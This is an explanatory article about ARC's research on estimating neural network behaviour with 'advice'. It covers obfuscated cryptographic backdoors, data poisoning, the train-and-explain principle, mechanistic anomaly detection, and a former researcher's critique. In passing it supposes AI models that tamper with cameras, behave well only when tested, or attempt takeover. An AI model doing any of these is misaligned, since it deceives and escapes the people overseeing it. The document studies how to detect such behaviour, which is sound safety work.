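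Complete tensors are practical only for low degrees. With 256 inputs, a tensor of degree eight has about 1.8 × 10^19 entries. If a network's important structure were of high degree, the advice would have to specify individual coefficients, as it does when it specifies the inputs in a parity.

### What a test on planted structure would have to measure

A researcher could build a suitable test network by writing its weights directly, since ReLU units can reproduce the gates of a small circuit. The researcher would then know the true average from the design. Training might not work for hash-like functions, since language models in Kaneko's experiments did not learn a trigger rule whose key was fully random.

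The basic experiment would measure the estimator's error with and without advice, and compare it with the error of sampling using the same amount of compute. Suppose a network has two outputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a planted parity makes them agree 60% of the time. Their product has an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96. A default estimate of 0 has a squared error of 0.04, about 4% of the variance, which a sampler would match after 24 runs. With the compute budget of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a sampler's squared error would be about 0.0015% of the variance, so good advice would have to make the estimator's error at least that low. If the outputs always agreed, the test would be useless, because a sampler would get the exact answer from a single run.

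The test would also need controls. The estimator should not improve when it receives irrelevant advice of the same length, and it should not report planted structure in ordinary random networks. Repeating the test with parities of three, four, eight and more values would show whether the estimator's accuracy depends on the number of values once it has been told about the parity.

It is also important to measure how much work it takes to find the advice. One process could search the finished weights, and another could keep a record while the network is built or trained. The theorems on undetectable backdoors imply that searching the weights must fail on some constructions, but they leave open whether keeping a record can succeed. Counting only the estimator's running time would provide little information about either process.

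We would learn almost nothing about a hidden trigger from the average output, so the test should measure how well the estimator predicts the network's behavior when the trigger condition holds, and whether it can find that condition in the weights.

Random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, could provide an intermediate test without anyone having to plant structure in them. ARC expects them to be much harder to estimate than multilayer perceptrons, because reusing the weights makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. They are also closer in form to SHA-256, which applies nearly the same operation 64 times.

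## Arguments over whether explanations must fail on cryptographic constructions

With no tests on planted structure, the case for and against explanations rests mainly on argument. People who disagree about it may have any of three claims in mind:

- A short explanation of the network's behavior exists.
- Someone can find that explanation efficiently from the finished network.
- Someone can find it efficiently by watching the network being made.

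Cryptography gives little reason to doubt that explanations exist, because whoever built a backdoor could explain it. An enormous coincidence that nobody planned would give more reason for doubt, but the no-coincidence conjecture is that every such coincidence has an explanation.

Cryptography threatens the claim that someone can always find the explanation in the finished network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender reading certain obfuscated circuits can barely do better than guess whether an input triggers a backdoor. This theorem doesn't cover a defender who watched the attacker insert the backdoor.

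ARC accepts the theorem's lesson and plans to record a model's structure as training adds it. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Winer writes that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, standard analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Under ARC's plan, whenever the model learns a fact, such as that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys ozone, the same fact would go into the estimator's advice. Winer thinks it is infeasible to extract all these facts from a finished model, but probably possible to extract them during training. Winer also loosely accepts others' description of this plan as training a second model known to be honest.

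### An explainer that runs alongside training

ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for this setting, which it calls "train and explain", involves three algorithms. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed contains every random choice in the run, including the starting weights and the order of the data. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces advice E(s), and it can run for at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator G receives the weights, the advice, a random question c and an error tolerance ε.

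The principle is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every training algorithm T has an explainer E, such that G is mechanistic, takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfies

average of [G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − μ]² ≤ ε² × average of V.

Here μ and V are the mean and variance of the trained network's output for question c, and both averages are over random seeds and questions. The estimator can therefore do badly on a few unlucky training runs if it does well on the rest.

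ARC treats its original principle as the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can choose the worst possible weights and E can choose the most helpful advice. It expects that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can succeed under the same limit. If explaining takes as long as training, a developer pays twice as much for the model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

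The principle guarantees that every training algorithm T has an explainer E, which can be different for each T, but it doesn't provide a way to find E. Researchers would only have to find the explainer for gradient descent, the standard training method, once, but an explainer for an attacker's private code might have to contain facts that only the attacker knows.

### When the observer sees the key

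Suppose an attacker's training code draws a 256-bit key from the seed, builds the punctured function described earlier, and then obfuscates it. An explainer that runs the same code can copy the key before the obfuscation hides it. This takes no longer than the attack, and a defender with the key can recognize the trigger.

The record is useful even if the attacker doesn't know the trigger. For example, the code might pick a random string y and make the model misbehave when f(x) = y, where f is easy to compute, hard to reverse and never gives two inputs the same output. If f's outputs have the same length as its inputs, exactly one trigger exists, and nobody knows it. The record won't contain the trigger, but it will show where the check is, so the estimator can estimate what the model does if the check passes. Someone could give the same help with the RSA-2048 model.

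A backdoor is harder to explain when it was planted before the training run. Suppose a company downloads a model with an obfuscated backdoor and trains it further. An observer sees scrambled weights that change slightly during the run, so the record contains no more information about the key than the downloaded model does. Formally, a suitable explainer still exists, because someone could write the key into its code. The principle can therefore be true even if nobody who watches the run can explain the backdoor.

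The same difficulty arises when the training code is itself obfuscated and contains the key, because the observer can record every operation and still not understand any of them.

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 said that, in practice, a developer might refuse to start again, offering ARC only the later training of an existing base model. The researcher believed that ARC thought this could be fatal to its plans, and that the developer might have to train a new model from scratch.

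The train-and-explain principle assumes that the seed is truly random, so it offers no guarantee when an attacker tampers with the random numbers. In the Fourier backdoor, the attacker supplies vectors that look Gaussian but line up with a secret direction, and the observer sees the vectors but not the direction. The assumption holds again if the client supplies the random numbers, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested.

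Poisoned training data is at least visible during the training run. Kaneko's defender, who has as many labeled examples as the attacker, could recover a trigger rule about as well as the model could learn it. But poisoned data weakens one part of ARC's plan. ARC refuses to trust samples of a model's behavior because training has optimized the model to look good to people. Winer is still willing to learn about the world's data from samples, since nothing has optimized nature in that way. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, where an attacker has chosen some of the data.

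Even if explanations never failed on these constructions, a defender would still need a way to judge individual inputs, because a rare trigger barely affects an average over ordinary inputs. ARC's proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag an input if the model's output looks good for a different reason than usual. Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all.

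### Why explaining might cost no more than training

A planted backdoor is in one respect an easy case for someone observing how the model was made, because the attacker knows the explanation before hiding it. Gradient descent changes the weights to improve the model's predictions without ever producing an explanation of why the changes help. Even with a complete record of the training run, finding an explanation might still require a hard search.

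In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano argued that searching for an explanation might be computationally feasible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of one of its behaviors needs no more parameters than that, then finding it by random search should take no longer than finding the model that way.

Real training improves a model step by step, so the argument has to work for each step. Suppose a simple training method tries 1,000 random changes to the weights and keeps the best one. If the matching change to the explanation takes no more information to specify than the change to the weights, around 1,000 tries should be enough to find it. If it takes 20 more bits, the search needs about a million times as many tries. ARC admits that gradient descent is harder to analyze than this search, but finds it plausible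 that the argument also applies to it.

An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. Yet explaining a correlation between some of its cells may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

Christiano's answer uses the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only if they often appear by chance, which requires a simulation with enough random cells. For example, if a pattern appears once in a million random patches, a simulation must contain millions of patches to show its effects, and searching a similar number would find the pattern. The proposed bound on the resources an explanation needs therefore includes the computation used to run the model as well as to find it.

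This reasoning doesn't help with a cryptographic key that the observer missed. The attacker obtains a 256-bit key with a single random draw, while someone who searches for it afterwards needs about 2^255 tries on average. A search that uses no more computation than the attack will practically never find the key, so the explainer can match the attacker only by seeing the original draw.

In 2022, Christiano knew of no strong argument for the bound and no convincing counterexample. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, to which Christiano gives less than even odds. The evidence for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics, where people found thousands of phenomena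 by hand and also explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated phenomena, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can also find their explanations.

The history of mathematics is limited evidence for this. Mathematicians choose which phenomena to study, and they may take decades to understand one. Finding a phenomenon and explaining it can both count as work "by hand" even if the explanation takes a hundred times as long, a ratio that would be impractical for a large model.

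### Primes and the numbers that imitate them

Christiano's own hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random a below n and dividing a^n by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a. Almost every composite number fails for some a, but the Carmichael numbers are composite and pass for every a.

The smallest Carmichael number, a composite that passes the Fermat primality test for every base coprime to it, is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its three prime factors. Primes pass the same test through a different and much simpler mechanism.

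ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may predict a smiling person because someone is there and happy, or because someone will tamper with the camera. If nobody can efficiently tell which mechanism produced a prediction, a system that searches for plans with good predictions may choose tampering. Similarly, someone who searches for a large prime with a special property, using only the Fermat test, may end up with a Carmichael number if the property is much more common among composite numbers.

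Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which also looks at square roots of 1. For n = 561 and a = 2, 2^280 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1, so 561 must be composite.

The worry is that a learning process could find the Fermat test without finding the Rabin–Miller test, which is better but more complicated. ARC knew of no automatic way to derive the Rabin–Miller test from the Fermat test, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. A general method for separating mechanisms would have to discover it without any built-in knowledge of numbers.

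In 2022, Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out this kind of tampering. If no efficient test exists for telling mechanisms apart, no training signal can teach a model to perform one, and understanding the model's internals doesn't provide one either. ARC suggested two fallbacks. The first is to make sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the task honestly. The second, less demanding, is to make them robust enough that only a deliberate attempt could fool them, and then try to detect the attempt.

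Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, separates two meanings of "distinguishable". The weaker is that an efficient test exists for a particular model, and the stronger is that an efficient algorithm can construct the test when given the model. An efficient test exists for an obfuscated backdoor with a single trigger x*, since a program with x* written into it can compare each input with x*. But the theorem on obfuscated circuits implies that no efficient algorithm can construct a reliable test from the finished circuit. Christiano's conjecture could therefore still hold in the weaker sense, but only the stronger sense would give a defender a test to use.

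### Treating a random-looking part as chance

Part of a network may have no further explanation because it behaves like a random function. Good advice can identify that part and describe how the rest of the network uses it. Suppose a network hashes its input and uses the first bit of the digest to choose between two subnetworks, whose outputs average 0.2 and 0.6. The advice can be to treat the bit as a fair coin, independent of both subnetworks, so that the estimator gives 0.4 without analyzing the hash function.

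If the hash function reads only ten input bits, the estimator can do better by computing all 1,024 cases, as with the circuit whose average was 49%. Christiano distinguishes a model's learned structure, which ARC wants to capture completely, from the unstructured detail in its behavior. The amount of this detail is exponentially large, so no advice could list it all. The estimator instead works out more of it as it gets more computing time.

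Winer illustrates this with the task of estimating an average over the numbers below 2^30. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. If someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 with the value +1, the checked values add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the values are independent divides 40 by 2^30 and gets about 0.00000004, because under that assumption the checked values give no information about the others.

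If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from 0, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer. Choosing at random which numbers to check wouldn't make the estimator less mechanistic.

In June 2026, Winer wrote that mathematicians had proved that the values are +1 about half the time, but had not proved that they are independent, and that independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the average over long ranges stays almost as close to 0 as it would for independent coin flips. The mechanistic estimate assumes independence. ARC is betting that if this assumption fails, there is a reason that someone could supply as advice.

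Calling part of a network random doesn't always fully explain it. If the network contains two copies of the same hash function, the advice must also include that fact. Calling an obfuscated pseudorandom function random also doesn't show whether someone has changed its output on a trigger x*.

ARC judges an explanation by how well it answers random questions, and a random question would almost never concern x*. In a 2026 comment, an ARC researcher added that answering a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may require another n bits of advice. If the input is 256 bits long, stating x* takes 256 bits, so the advice could include a 256-bit key, though someone would still have to find that key.

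### Weights chosen for being unlucky

A search can make an unstructured function look structured. ARC allows the estimator to be given advice that training picked an unusually unlucky function, even though the estimator cannot check this. To verify its advice, the estimator would need extra running time proportional to |θ|, the number of bits in the network's parameters.

An example shows where this factor comes from. Suppose the network's 1,000 bits of parameters select one of 2^1000 random functions, each mapping 30-bit inputs to 0 or 1. A typical function's average output differs from 0.5 by about 0.000015. For the most extreme of the 2^1000 functions, the difference is about √(2 × 1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 37 times as large, so the average is roughly 0.50057 or 0.49943.

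An estimator given only the fact that the function is random outputs 0.5. This is at least as accurate as sampling until the sampler uses about 775,000 runs. Beyond that, sampling is more accurate, and checking the same number of inputs barely helps the estimator, because those checks give no information about the other billion. But if the estimator gets about 1,400 times as many runs as the sampler, it can check all 2^30 inputs and find the exact average. Apart from a constant, 1,400 is the number of bits in the parameters. With a billion bits, the estimator would need far too much extra compute, and ARC prefers to let it treat its advice as correct.

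Under ARC's rule, advice should include unusual results that arose from the way training chose the weights, but not those that arose by accident. In the version with unlimited computation, ARC is also comfortable with advice that an all-knowing adversary picked the weights, if one did.

ARC allows this trust mainly because the train-and-explain principle already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. The guarantee covers whatever advice the explainer produces, so the estimator doesn't need to check each claim. This makes sense if the defender runs the explainer, but much less sense if a vendor supplies both the model and the advice, since the vendor could describe a circuit with a planted bias as an ordinary random function. The estimator can check a key or calculate a cumulant once someone has pointed it out, but it has no general way to verify that a circuit lacks structure.

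### Advice as compression

ARC still needs a language in which to write advice, and its best guess is some form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while printing a million random bits takes a program about a million bits long.

Sophistication measures the structure in a string. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A string of zeros and a string of random bits both score low. Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't measure structure, because it is high for the random bits even though "random" describes everything important about them. For a neural network, the hope is to find a distribution from which its weights look like an ordinary random draw. An estimator that works on typical members of that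 distribution could then handle the network.

Running time matters too. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce its weights. But running that program would repeat the entire training. Winer suggests that advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

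ARC has outlined how an estimator could use such advice. It calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. The approach has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that works without advice on every program that isn't efficiently compressible.
2. For any other program, supply the compressed version as advice. The estimator checks that it rebuilds the original, and then applies the method from step 1 to the compressed version.

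This argument relies on structure always making compression possible. If a network's structure would mislead an estimator, someone who understands that structure should be able to describe the network more briefly. For example, if a network has two identical blocks of a million weights each, they could store one block and an instruction to copy it.

Pseudorandom generators test this idea. An explainer with a generator's 128-bit seed could immediately compress a million bits of its output enormously, but nobody can efficiently find that compression from the output alone.

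Obfuscation raises a further problem even when the explainer has recorded the original program, the obfuscator and its random choices. A program that uses this short description still rebuilds the scrambled circuit and runs it, so the estimator benefits only if it also knows that obfuscation doesn't change what a program does. The obfuscator may also take too long to meet ARC's time limit for rebuilding the circuit.

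Building the estimator in step 1 would itself be a major achievement. The matching sampling principle implies that some estimator can handle randomly chosen programs without advice, and that with enough time it approaches the right answer for every program, including highly structured ones. ARC expects that such an estimator would have to search for structure systematically. ARC is unsure whether an explainer could learn compressed descriptions at the same pace as training, but considers the approach worth exploring.

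None of this has yet worked on a serious example. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be a strong warning sign. Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. Explaining the ones in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small test networks, would be a major milestone.

### A former insider's objections

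The researcher who left ARC in January 2025, after more than a year working on these plans, published a detailed critique that year. It challenges the claims that explanations exist and that they can be found and used.

One objection concerns the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but neither the researcher nor ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to maintain either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. The researcher thought this was an awkward commitment for a safety plan to depend on. One unexplained example doesn't refute the principle, though, because people often find explanations long after they notice a pattern.

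Another objection concerned how an explainer should divide its effort. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explainer that rewards deeper explanations could use all its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. A hash function could waste the explainer's effort in the same way, because there is always another bit to account for.

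The researcher also doubted that ARC could decide which facts need no explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. But if an explainer is allowed to accept such facts without analysis, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" and miss deception. At the time, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid this problem.

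In a 2026 reply, ARC changed its position. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and accepts unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source. For instance, if a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to predict that figure from the program's workings and the rules of chess, more accurately than by playing games with the same amount of computation. ARC also no longer sees a need to choose which questions deserve effort. One explanation, about as long as the model, should cover all the model's learned structure, and extra computing time should handle the unstructured remainder.

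This makes ARC's claim easier to test but also more ambitious, as the reply acknowledges. It also means ARC can't set aside a hash function or an obfuscated backdoor as a brute fact about the world, because both are purely computational. For each, ARC has to provide the right advice or show that the remainder behaves like chance.

The last group of objections concerns how a developer could use the estimates. For the model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, the estimated rate of catastrophe is too small to guide training. ARC wants adversarial training to include distributions of inputs that nobody can sample from, such as inputs that contain those factors. The former researcher expected that describing such distributions realistically would be very hard, and that guessing which ones would make a model misbehave would be even harder.

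The researcher also doubted that anyone could estimate the probability of many ordinary rare events. One example was the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes a reply of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in many unlikely ways, and an estimator would have to account for all of them. ARC usually responded that its estimates need only reflect what the model itself knows, but the researcher never worked out what that meant.

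Christiano's current answer is to ask the estimator about a model's behavior in its present situation. A user could ask, for example, how likely an investigation of an incident would be to uncover something terrible. If the estimator captures how the model works, Christiano expects this probability to jump when the model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would also escape the investigation. With an obfuscated backdoor, the estimator could reliably produce that jump only if its advice included the key or something equally informative.

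The former researcher gave ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of success and reported that colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. In 2026, Christiano estimated about a 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
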